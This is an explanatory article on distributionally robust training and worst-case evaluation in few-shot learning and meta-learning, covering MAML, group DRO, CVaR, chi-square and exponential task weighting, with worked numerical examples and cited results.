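# Training for the hardest tasks and groups: distributionally robust methods in few-shot learning and meta-learning

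## What are few-shot tasks, and what is reweighted in training?

Few-shot learning means learning new things from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes, often from hundreds of pictures of each. A few-shot classifier is given perhaps one picture of each of several classes that were absent from its training, and must then sort further pictures into those classes. Researchers usually score it by its average accuracy over many such tasks, but a classifier with a good average can still do very badly on some of them. Distributionally robust methods try to fix this by changing how much different parts of the training data count.

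### One task, and training on many

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In a typical few-shot task, a model gets one labelled drawing of each of five characters it has never seen, and then has to sort new drawings of the same five. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) built its experiments around this kind of problem, called an N-way K-shot task, which has N new classes and K labelled examples of each. The Omniglot example is 5-way 1-shot, so random guessing would get 1/N of the answers right, or 20%.

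The model adapts on the five labelled drawings, called the support set, and the experimenter then scores it on the further drawings, called the query set. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses these names to avoid confusing each task's own small training and test sets with the larger training and test data that contain them. A task is also called an "episode".

Vinyals and colleagues trained their model on the principle that "test and train conditions must match", so they gave it a long series of small classification problems, with different characters each time, instead of one large problem. On Omniglot, they used 1,200 characters for the training tasks and the rest for the test tasks. Training a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one is called meta-learning.

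One of the most popular methods is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting weights from which one or a few training steps on a support set produce a good model for that task. With a single step, the objective fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta;S_i);\ Q_i\big)$$

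Here θ stands for the network's starting weights and m for the number of training tasks. Sᵢ and Qᵢ are the support and query sets of task i. The loss L(θ; D) is a number that grows with the errors a network with weights θ makes on data D. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size.

In the formula, the network starts at θ and takes one gradient descent step on the support set to get weights fitted to task i. The loss of those weights is then measured on the query set. Training adjusts θ to lower the average of this loss over all m tasks, while the fitted weights are used only for their own task. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this as an inner loop that adapts to a task and an outer loop that improves the starting point.

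The outer loop has to differentiate through the inner step, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML leaves them out to save computation and loses little accuracy. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07% accuracy for first-order MAML and 48.70% for full MAML, a difference well within the margin of error.

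MAML is less well regarded than it was in 2017, and ordinary training on all the classes at once can match it in few-shot classification. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.51% accuracy for ordinary training and 94.46% for MAML. With 30% label noise, MAML did much better, with 80.72% against 64.65%. Large models can also adapt without a gradient step when a user puts a few worked examples in the input before a new query. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) counts this "in-context learning" as another instance of meta-learning. The worked examples serve as the support set, and somebody still has to decide which tasks go into training and in what proportions.

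### The average is a choice of weights

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples. The MAML objective has the same form, but meta-learning, as Finn and colleagues write, "treats entire tasks as training examples".

The factor 1/m gives every sampled task the same weight, so the total weight on each kind of task depends on how many tasks of that kind were sampled. If 90% of the sampled tasks are of one kind, that kind carries 90% of the weight.

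Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, built Omniglot tasks in which all the characters come from a single alphabet, and had MAML draw each alphabet in proportion to the number of different character sets it can form. An alphabet of 40 characters contains 658,008 sets of five, and an alphabet of 20 characters contains 15,504, so the larger one is drawn 42 times as often. For sets of twenty, the ratio is about 138 billion to one, because the smaller alphabet can form only one set. After 20-way 1-shot training, the same MAML model had an accuracy on the 25 training alphabets of 99.2% when each alphabet was weighted by its frequency in training, 76.5% when all alphabets were weighted equally, and 33.9% on the worst alphabet.

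Differences in difficulty can make the problem worse. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues trained a network to learn sine curves from a few points. Curves with a large amplitude are harder because they are less smooth and a poor fit produces larger errors. The training data held 95 easy kinds of curve and 5 hard ones, all equally common. Lowering the loss by 0.1 on every easy kind therefore reduces the average loss as much as lowering it by 1.9 on every hard kind. Training on the average can thus lead a network with limited capacity to fit the easy kinds at the expense of the hard ones.

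The plain average is the right thing to minimize if future tasks arrive in the same proportions as the training tasks and every error is equally bad. The argument for other weights is that one of these conditions may not hold.

### Examples, groups and whole tasks

The smallest unit that can be given a weight is a single example. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) trained programs to find objects in photographs. Such a program examines thousands of candidate regions per image, and regions of plain background may outnumber objects 70 to 1. Their method computes the loss on all the regions of two images, about 4,000, removes near-duplicates, and trains only on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. In effect, those 128 get a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

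A weight can also apply to a group of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group, because it had learned to rely on the background. As a remedy, they studied group DRO, which trains on the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

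In meta-learning, the unit that is reweighted can be a whole task, with its support and query sets. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train a small auxiliary model on the losses from earlier tasks to predict which candidate tasks the main model will handle badly. They then use those tasks in the next round of training. Their motivating example is driving, where accidents are rare in the training data but matter disproportionately.

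Picking hard examples requires only their losses, but a high loss may just mean that the label is wrong. Group weights require someone to define the groups and label each training example with its group. Task weights apply to everything in a task, so they do little for a few hard images scattered across otherwise easy tasks.

Training can give any unit more weight by multiplying its loss by a number above one or by sampling it more often. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes both as common practice. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) explain in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that if a group should make up a share *a* of the data but makes up a share *f* of the sample, multiplying its loss by *a*/*f* corrects the average. Drawing the group with probability *a* gives the same average.

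Multiplying the loss and balanced sampling affect training differently on the Waterbirds dataset. For each of the four groups to count for a quarter of the loss, the losses on the 56 images of waterbirds on land must be multiplied by about 21. A random batch of 128 images contains one or two of these images on average, and more than a fifth of batches contain none. The group therefore has no effect on many training updates and a very large effect on others. Balanced sampling puts about 32 images from the group in every batch, but it shows the network the same 56 images repeatedly.

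An and colleagues found that such jolts can change where training ends up. Their toy problem had one adjustable number and two valleys, and the group behind the deeper valley made up 10% of the sample but should have counted for 60%. With multiplied losses, a run that started near the better solution jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while with resampling it stayed near the better one. The learning rate was large and the example was designed to show the effect, but the same instability can arise wherever a rare group gets a large multiplier.

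### Old groups, new tasks, new domains

Extra weight in training helps only if it suits the data the model is later used on, which can differ from the training data in several ways.

Sometimes the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten data sets from real applications, calls this subpopulation shift. In one of its cases, a model recognizes land use in satellite images. The training data include images from both the Americas and Africa, but accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and only 32.8% for Africa, so a user who works only in Africa gets the lower accuracy. The error on any mixture of the training groups is a weighted average of the errors on each group, so it cannot exceed the error on the worst one.

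The usual few-shot test instead uses new classes from the same source as the training classes. For example, a model trained on some Omniglot characters is tested on others.

A third possibility is a new domain, a source of data not used in training. WILDS includes tumour detection in a hospital outside the training set and animal recognition from new camera traps. In few-shot learning, Triantafillou and colleagues tested first-order MAML on unseen Omniglot characters after two kinds of training. When trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it had seen no handwriting and scored 55.55%. When trained on eight data sets, including other Omniglot characters, it scored 83.92%.

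Training on a wider mix of data did not always help. Accuracy on traffic signs, which neither version had trained on, fell from 50.93% with ImageNet alone to 42.91% with all eight sources. The limit that holds for mixtures of known groups does not apply here, because a new domain may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. Papers often use "distribution shift" for all of these situations, so a claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows whether the test groups were in the training data.

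### When the worst cases matter more than the average

An average accuracy of 95% can mean that a system fails every user one time in twenty, or that it works perfectly for nineteen users out of twenty and always fails for the other one. Collins and colleagues name two uses where this difference is serious: fingerprint recognition in security systems and face recognition across demographic groups, both from a few images.

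NIST, the US standards institute, has tested face recognition algorithms for differences between groups, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people with records of age, sex, and race or country of birth. Its *FRTE Demographics* page tracks how error rates vary by age, sex and race; the summary table dates from March 2025. When police or border officers search a database for a face, a false match puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. If false matches are concentrated in one group, its members bear most of that risk, whatever the overall error rate. A few-shot system used for the same searches would face the same problem, though NIST's tests are not specific to few-shot methods.

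Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, give the example of humanoid robots that adapt quickly to walking on plain roads but may struggle on rough ones. A fall on rough ground does the same physical harm however well the robot walks on smooth ground. They therefore train on the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of tasks, known as conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. When the fraction covers all tasks, this is ordinary meta-learning, and as the fraction shrinks, it approaches training on the single worst task.

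## How is tail performance measured, and when is a gain real?

A few-shot evaluation produces one accuracy per test task, often for 500 or more tasks, and most papers reduce these to the mean and its 95% confidence interval. Neither shows how low accuracy can fall on a single task. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) objected in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* that most users have one support set and get one result, so an average over 500 attempts is of little use to them.

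Their example is LR-DC, which uses the training classes to generate artificial examples of new classes. They tested it on 500 5-way 1-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet, with 75 query images per task. Its mean accuracy is 68.57% in their comparison table and 68.96% in their text. It scored 37.33% (28 of 75 images) on its worst task and close to 100% on its best.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

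Fu and colleagues give LR-DC's 95% confidence interval as 68.07% to 69.85%. It is easy to take this for the range in which most tasks fall, but it only shows how precisely the 500 tasks locate the mean. The spread across tasks follows from it:

$$\sigma = \frac{Z\sqrt{n}}{1.96}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, n is the number of tasks and Z is half the width of the interval. With Z = 0.89 and n = 500, σ is 10.2 points, close to the 10.28 in their table. A task one standard deviation below the mean scores about 58%, far below the interval.

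A small Z may simply result from running many tasks. Two other methods, MixtFSL and CGCS, had almost the same standard deviation (9.87 and 10.20), but their published intervals were ±0.79 and ±0.20. By the formula, the first interval came from about 600 tasks and the second from about 10,000.

The confidence interval can be too narrow even for the mean. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual practice of letting the same image appear in many tasks. One of its data sets, a collection of textures, has 840 test images, and each task uses 100, so 600 tasks reuse the same images many times. For a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model, the interval was ±0.52 points with reuse and ±4.50 without. The narrow interval accounts only for drawing new tasks from the same 840 images, while the wide one also accounts for drawing new images.

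### The worst of n tasks depends on n

LR-DC's worst score of 37% needs no special explanation, because a normal distribution predicts about that score for the lowest of 500 tasks. The lowest of 500 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, and 68.57 − 3.04 × 10.28 is about 37. Normality is a reasonable assumption here because *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) found that the difficulty of 10,000 mini-ImageNet test tasks was approximately normal.

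The table shows the same prediction next to the results of six of the eight existing methods that Fu and colleagues compared on these tasks. All figures are percentages, except σ, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Mean | σ | Worst of 500 | Worst of 500 predicted by a bell curve | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-Cosine | 61.72 | 10.12 | 24.27 | 31 | 36.13 |
| MixtFSL | 64.31 | 9.87 | 30.67 | 34 | 35.07 |
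| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 9.18 | 37.58 | 37 | 42.87 |
| PT+NCM | 65.35 | 10.20 | 32.00 | 34 | 38.13 |
| CGCS | 67.02 | 10.20 | 38.70 | 36 | 44.00 |
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 10.28 | 37.33 | 37 | 42.72 |

The prediction is off by up to seven points, so the near-perfect match for LR-DC is partly luck. If scores followed the bell curve, the lowest of 500 would vary from one set of 500 tasks to the next with a standard deviation of nearly four points.

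Fu and colleagues stress that the methods rank differently by worst task than by mean. Their main example is S2M2_R, which is 3.64 points below LR-DC on average but 0.25 points above it on the worst task. This is weak evidence, because a single query image counts for 1.33 points. The means also come from the original papers, while the worst cases come from reruns. A later table lists a baseline that uses S2M2_R's pretraining and has exactly the same tail figures as S2M2_R, with a mean of 67.86%. If this is the same run, the gap in means is 0.71 points instead of 3.64.

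The larger problem with worst-of-n accuracy is that it falls as n grows. If task accuracies follow a bell curve with LR-DC's mean and spread, the expected worst accuracy is 43% for 100 tasks, 37% for 500, 35% for 1,000 and 29% for 10,000. A paper that tests on 100 tasks will therefore, on average, report a better worst case than one that tests the same model on 500, so the two figures aren't comparable.

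### Fixed fractions and fixed groups

CVaR avoids this problem because it averages over a stated fraction of tasks. Under the same bell curve, CVaR at level 0.9, the mean of the worst 10%, is 50.5% however many tasks the researcher runs. Fu and colleagues in effect report CVaR, since their worst 10 and worst 100 of 500 tasks are the worst 2% and 20%. For LR-DC, the mean of the worst 100 was 53.54%, compared with 54.2% under the bell curve.

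*Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the usual sample estimate of CVaR as biased but consistent, meaning that it can be off on average in a small sample but converges to the true value as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks, the worst 10% is a single task. In the LR-DC example, that task's score would average 52.7% over repeated samples, about two points better than the true value.

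Measuring performance on a small tail takes a lot of data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that, with n samples and a tail fraction α, any estimator can have an error of order 1/√(αn). Measuring performance on the worst 10% of tasks can therefore require about ten times as many tasks as measuring the mean with the same guaranteed precision.

A recent test of AI agents illustrates both the use of CVaR and this weakness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had language models collect and clean records from a deliberately faulty data service, and ran each model 50 times. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal mean scores, 0.930 and 0.924 out of 1. Over the worst 20% of runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Haiku 0.799. But the worst 20% is only ten runs, and GPT-5 scored zero on at least one of them.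 If one such run had scored 0.8 instead, the gap would have vanished. GPT-5 did better on a different reliability measure, scoring at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, against 60% for Haiku.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of tail performance by whether groups are defined in advance. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest score over predefined groups, so it requires knowing what the bad cases have in common. CVaR is the average over the worst-off samples and can be used without that knowledge. The 60.0% for the worst group in Waterbirds is a worst-group accuracy. It shows which images the network fails on, which a CVaR figure alone does not, but a group can score badly by chance.

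### A worst task among equals

Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% on each of 20 tasks, and a researcher scores each task on 100 independent queries. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72.5%. The highest will be about 87.5%, and the 15-point gap between them is due entirely to sampling noise.

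CVaR does not remove this noise, since the worst two of the 20 tasks would average about 73.5%. Using 1,000 queries per task reduces it, raising the apparent worst accuracy to about 77.6%. Another remedy is to pick the worst task using half of the queries and score it on the other half, where its accuracy would average 80% in this example.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in common measures of the gap between demographic groups. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people each had a true accuracy of 80%, but the measured accuracies still varied from group to group. Their correction subtracts the average variance due to sampling from the variance of the group scores. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds a second layer of noise. Uncorrected 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true variance of zero in all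 1,000 repetitions, while intervals corrected for both layers included it in 99.7%.

The same subtraction works for few-shot tasks. With 75 queries per task, sampling noise can account for at most about a quarter of the variance in LR-DC's scores, so most of the spread reflects real differences in accuracy between tasks. Removing that much variance would reduce the standard deviation from 10.3 points to about 8.8 and raise the expected lowest score among 500 tasks from 37% to about 42%.

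### Unlucky support sets and hard kinds of task

Mean accuracy and the average over the worst 10% of tasks don't show whether failures are spread across groups or concentrated in one. For example, two models might be tested on ten alphabets with 100 tasks each. In every alphabet, the first model scores 90% on 90 tasks and 40% on the other 10, because some support sets happen to contain misleading drawings. The second model scores 90% on every task in nine alphabets and 40% on every task in the tenth. Both models have a mean of 85% and a worst-10% average of 40%.

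*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that CVaR over all outcomes ignores this difference. To see it, an evaluator has to average within each kind of task before looking at the tail. In the example, the worst alphabet averages 85% in the first case and 40% in the second. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) takes this approach, estimating the expected loss for people or cases with given characteristics and then taking the CVaR of those expected losses. In few-shot learning, averaging this way requires testing the same classes with many different support sets.

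The choice of support set alone can greatly change accuracy. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for the worst support set for each task. Their program tried 400 candidate images for one class, kept the most damaging, and moved on to the next class. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, MAML averaged 56.52% with random support images and 5.91% with the worst ones found, well below the 20% expected from random guessing. Most of the images they inspected looked normal and had correct labels. Searching so many combinations is an extreme form of worst-of-n, so the 5.91% figure gives little indication of how often users would draw such a bad support set.

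Extra weight in training can help with a difficulty that recurs. If one alphabet is hard, a task sampler can select it more often, and the model will be better prepared when tasks from that alphabet appear again. Extra weight helps much less when a task is hard because of an unlucky drawing of a new character, since the next task will have different characters and drawings.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training on the worst support sets they could find. For MetaOptNet-SVM, a method that refits only the final classifier for each task, worst-case accuracy rose from 9.74% to 93.47% on training tasks but fell from 5.27% to 4.97% on test tasks, which use new classes. Two other methods also improved on training tasks and barely changed on test tasks. The experiment covered one training scheme and two small-image data sets, so it does not rule out that reweighting can help with unlucky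 support sets. More labelled images are more likely to help. With ten per class, MAML's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 26.26%.

Some failures are partly due to chance and partly systematic. Basu, Sharaf and colleagues (2021), in *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning*, found a gap of about 50 points between the easiest and hardest test tasks, and traced many failures to a mismatch between support and query images. In one task, the model missed electric guitars when people also appeared in the picture. Chance determines which photographs end up in the support set, but cluttered photographs are a recurring difficulty, and training could give them more weight.

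### A remedy that does not reweight

Fu and colleagues tried to raise worst-case performance by making adaptation more stable. They fine-tuned only the last block of a pretrained network and its classifier. They also added a penalty for changing how the network represents images from its original training classes, which they call stability regularization. This keeps a handful of new images from overwriting what the network has already learned. They then averaged the predictions of four networks, each stabilized with a different quarter of the original training images.

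On 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks with the largest network, the full method raised mean accuracy from 67.86% to 69.59%. Accuracy on the worst of 500 tasks rose from 37.58% to 40.52%, and mean accuracy on the worst ten rose from 42.87% to 44.94%. Partial fine-tuning alone made all three measures slightly worse. The stability penalty produced most of the gain, and averaging four networks added little.

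The standard deviation fell only from 9.89 to 9.64 points, and with a smaller network it rose slightly. The method therefore improved the tail mainly by raising accuracy overall. That is useful, but it differs from narrowing the gap between hard and easy tasks, and worst-task accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

### What to look for in a report

A comparison of two methods should use the same fixed set of test tasks. Tasks that are hard for one method are usually hard for the other; Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on traffic signs. At that correlation, and if both methods' scores vary equally across tasks, using shared tasks estimates the difference in means about as precisely as using three times as many separately drawn tasks. In their 135 comparisons without recycled images, comparing the two methods' intervals gave a clear winner in 57,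 while comparing the methods task by task gave one in 94.

The number of test tasks also matters. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, criticize papers that test on as few as one to three tasks. On satellite images, they found that a single 1-shot result could plausibly be below 50% or above 80%. Their benchmark uses 600 tasks per data set, in the same order for every method. Even then, the worst 10% contains only 60 tasks, so researchers should report the size of the tail and the number of tasks and queries behind it. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because a fixed set of test tasks cannot show whether a gain came from one lucky training run.

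The last requirement is to choose the model using data other than the test tasks. Suppose a researcher saves ten equally good versions of a model, and their measured tail scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will look about three points better than average, which is as large as the worst-task gain that Fu and colleagues reported. Choosing the model on separate validation tasks prevents this error, although a rare group may have too few examples to set some aside.

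The same applies to the settings for adaptation, such as the learning rate. In one experiment by Luo and colleagues, average 1-shot accuracy on satellite images ranged from 42% to 71% depending on the settings. A user with one labelled image per class has no data left for choosing among them. Luo and colleagues propose averaging the predictions from a range of settings, which reached 70% without extra labels.

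## How does a worst-case goal turn into weights?

A researcher who wants a low loss on the worst 10% of tasks has set a goal, but has not yet decided how much each task should count in training. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) derives the weights from the goal. Suppose a model has these losses on ten equally common tasks:

0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 4.0

The mean loss is 1.0, and the hardest task contributes 40% of the total. Depending on the goal, DRO gives that task from 10% to 100% of the weight.

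### A maximum inside a minimum

DRO minimizes the highest average loss that any weighting in a chosen set can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i, and qᵢ is the weight of that task. In meta-learning, ℓᵢ is the loss on the query set after adaptation. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so q is a probability distribution over the tasks. The set 𝒬 contains the distributions the model should handle. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, describe the same two layers for decisions in general. The inner problem finds the distribution with the highest expected cost, and the outer problem picks the decision that minimizes this cost.

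During training, the inner maximum determines the weights. The program computes the losses, finds the q in 𝒬 that makes the weighted sum largest, and takes an ordinary gradient step on that sum. It can hold q fixed during the step because q already maximizes the sum, so a small adjustment to q would change the sum very little. The step changes the losses, so the program then computes new weights.

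If 𝒬 contains only equal weights, training is the same as ordinary training, and the objective in the example is 1.0. If 𝒬 contains every possible weighting, maximizing puts all the weight on the hardest task, and the objective is 4.0. The useful sets lie between these two.

### All mixtures of groups

In group DRO, 𝒬 consists of all mixtures of predefined groups. Since no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group, the loss is maximized by putting all the weight on that group. If each of the ten tasks is its own group, the hardest task gets 100% of the weight.

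With larger groups, the weights depend on how the tasks are grouped. If the five hardest tasks form one group and the five easiest the other, the groups' average losses are 1.66 and 0.34, and each hard task gets a weight of 20%. But if the hardest task is grouped with the four easiest, that group averages 1.04 and the other 0.96. Each of the four easiest tasks then gets 20%, as does the hardest, while the task with a loss of 2.0 gets nothing. A small improvement in the higher-loss group would also move all the weight to the other group, which is why practical group DRO algorithms shift the weights gradually.

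### A cap on each weight

CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of tasks, limits how far any single weight can rise. At level α, a task's weight can be at most 1/(1 − α) times its original weight of 1/n:

$$q_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}$$

The weighted sum is largest when the hardest tasks get as much weight as the cap allows. At level 0.7 the cap is one third, so the tasks with losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 get a third each and the objective is 2.33. At level 0.9 the cap is 100%, so the hardest task gets all the weight and the objective is 4.0. At level 0.75 the cap is 40%, so the two hardest tasks get 40% each, the third gets only the remaining 20%, and the objective is 2.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, note that loss distributions of this kind matter in practice because so many models are based on finite samples.

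The cap also determines how small an unlabelled group can be and still be protected. As Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, CVaR at level 0.9 is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the data. In the example, no three tasks can average more than 2.33, whatever they have in common. This bound doesn't cover smaller groups, so a single task can still have a loss of 4.0.

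### What the threshold does

CVaR can also be written without any weights, using one extra number ξ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\min_{\xi}\left\{\xi+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\xi,\,0)\right\}$$

To see why, take any weights that respect the cap and any number ξ. Because the weights add up to one,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\xi+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\xi)\le\xi+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\xi,\,0)$$

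The right-hand side is at least as large as CVaR for every ξ because it drops the tasks with losses below ξ, whose terms are negative, and gives every task above ξ the largest weight allowed. The two are equal when ξ lies at the edge of the tail, since the worst-case weights then also give the largest weight allowed to every task above ξ and zero to the tasks below it.

At level 0.7 in the example, ξ = 0 gives 3.33, ξ = 0.7 and ξ = 1.0 both give 2.33, and ξ = 2.0 gives 2.67. Raising ξ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts a third of it from the second term for each loss above ξ. The total therefore falls while more than three losses are above ξ and rises when fewer than three are, so any ξ from 0.7 to 1.0 minimizes it. In finance, the loss at the edge of the tail is called the value-at-risk.

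Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this approach for investment portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. A single minimization finds the threshold and lowers CVaR at the same time. The approach also helps in machine learning because it turns the min-max problem into a plain minimization over θ and ξ, with a separate term for each task. A random batch of any size then gives a gradient that is correct on average.

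The gradient is noisy, though. At level 0.9, only about one task in ten has a loss above a well-placed threshold ξ, and the formula multiplies the gradient of each such task by ten. If ξ is too high, a whole batch may contribute nothing to the update of θ. Some programs therefore re-estimate the threshold from each batch, as Wang and colleagues do in meta-learning. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization in Meta Learning* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that simple estimate with more accurate ones, because an error in the threshold changes which tasks count as the tail.

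### A limit on the total departure from equal weights

CVaR limits each weight separately. A chi-square ball instead limits how far the weights as a whole depart from equality:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n q_i-1)^2\le\rho$$

The left-hand side is zero when all the weights are equal and grows with the square of each weight's distance from that equal value. The number ρ is the radius of the ball.

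This set has a close link to variance. Write each weight as 1/n plus a change uᵢ. The changes add up to zero, so the weighted loss equals the mean loss plus the sum of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − mean). For a given total size of the changes, this sum is largest when each change is proportional to the task's distance from the mean. Working this out gives

$$\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\text{mean}+\sqrt{2\rho\cdot\text{variance}}$$

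In the example, the variance is 1.248. With ρ = 0.5, the objective is the mean plus one standard deviation, or 2.12. The hardest task gets 37% of the weight, the next hardest 19%, and the easiest 3%.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) give this derivation in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* and show that it is exact only if none of the resulting weights is negative. In the example, this condition holds up to ρ = 0.975. With a larger radius, the easiest tasks get zero weight and the objective is lower than the formula's value.

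They wanted a lower average loss on new data from the same source, rather than protection for a minority of hard tasks, so they made the radius shrink in proportion to 1/n. With a constant of 2, 1,000 tasks and the example's mean and variance, the objective would be only 1.07. Penalizing the spread directly is hard because the variance of the losses can have several local minima even when each loss has only one. The DRO version avoids this problem if the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper instead protects against a changed mix of tasks, and it keeps the radius fixed however much data there is.

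### Exponential weights

A penalty can take the place of a hard limit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the penalized objective subtracts τ times the divergence from equal weights:

$$\max_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log(n q_i)\right\}=\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)$$

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one task to another must bring no gain. This requires ℓᵢ − τ log(nqᵢ) to be the same for all tasks, so each weight must be proportional to the exponential of the loss:

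$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ is the temperature. At temperature 1 in the example, the hardest task gets 72% of the weight, the next 10%, and the easiest 1.6%. The weighted loss is 3.19 and the penalty is 1.16, which leaves an objective of 2.02. Putting all the weight on the hardest task would raise the weighted loss to 4.0, but the penalty would be log 10, or 2.30, leaving an objective of only 1.70. Equal weights have no penalty and give an objective of 1.0.

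The right-hand side of the penalized objective has a long history in statistics and optimization. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) brought it to machine learning as a general alternative to ordinary training, with a tilt parameter t equal to 1/τ. The longer version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), shows that a small positive tilt is roughly a penalty on the variance of the losses. At t = 0.1, for example, the mean plus half of t times the variance is 1.06, and the exact tilted loss is 1.07.

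A negative tilt gives tasks with higher losses less weight instead of more. At t = −1, the hardest of the ten tasks gets 0.4% of the weight. Li and colleagues use negative tilts when the highest losses probably come from bad data. The same formula can therefore emphasize hard cases or suppress outliers, but the losses alone are not enough to determine which is appropriate.

### Between the average and the maximum

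The table shows how the level and the temperature move the objective from the average towards the maximum in the ten-task example. The last column is the effective number of tasks, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is ten when all tasks have equal weight and one when a single task has all the weight.

| Rule | Objective | Weight of hardest task | Effective number of tasks |
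|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 10% | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 1.66 | 20% | 5 |
| CVaR at 0.7 | 2.33 | 33% | 3 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 4.00 | 100% | 1 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 0.5 | 2.12 | 37% | 5 |
| Exponential, temperature 10 | 1.07 | 13% | 9.8 |
| Exponential, temperature 2 | 1.43 | 36% | 5.5 |
| Exponential, temperature 1 | 2.02 | 72% | 1.9 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.5 | 2.86 | 97% | 1.1 |

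Like CVaR, exponential weights can give the average, at a very high temperature, or the worst case, as the temperature falls to zero. The objectives in the exponential rows include the penalty, so they are lower than the weighted losses.

CVaR at 0.5 and the chi-square ball have the same effective number of tasks, but CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the worst five tasks, while the chi-square ball gives the hardest task nearly twice as much weight as CVaR does. A chi-square ball is equivalent to a lower limit of n/(1 + 2ρ) on the effective number of tasks, so its worst-case weights give the highest weighted loss possible without going below that limit.

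The effect of temperature depends on the scale of the losses, a drawback that the CVaR level does not have. If training halves every loss in the example, the hardest task's weight at temperature 1 falls from 72% to 36%, although its loss is still four times the average.

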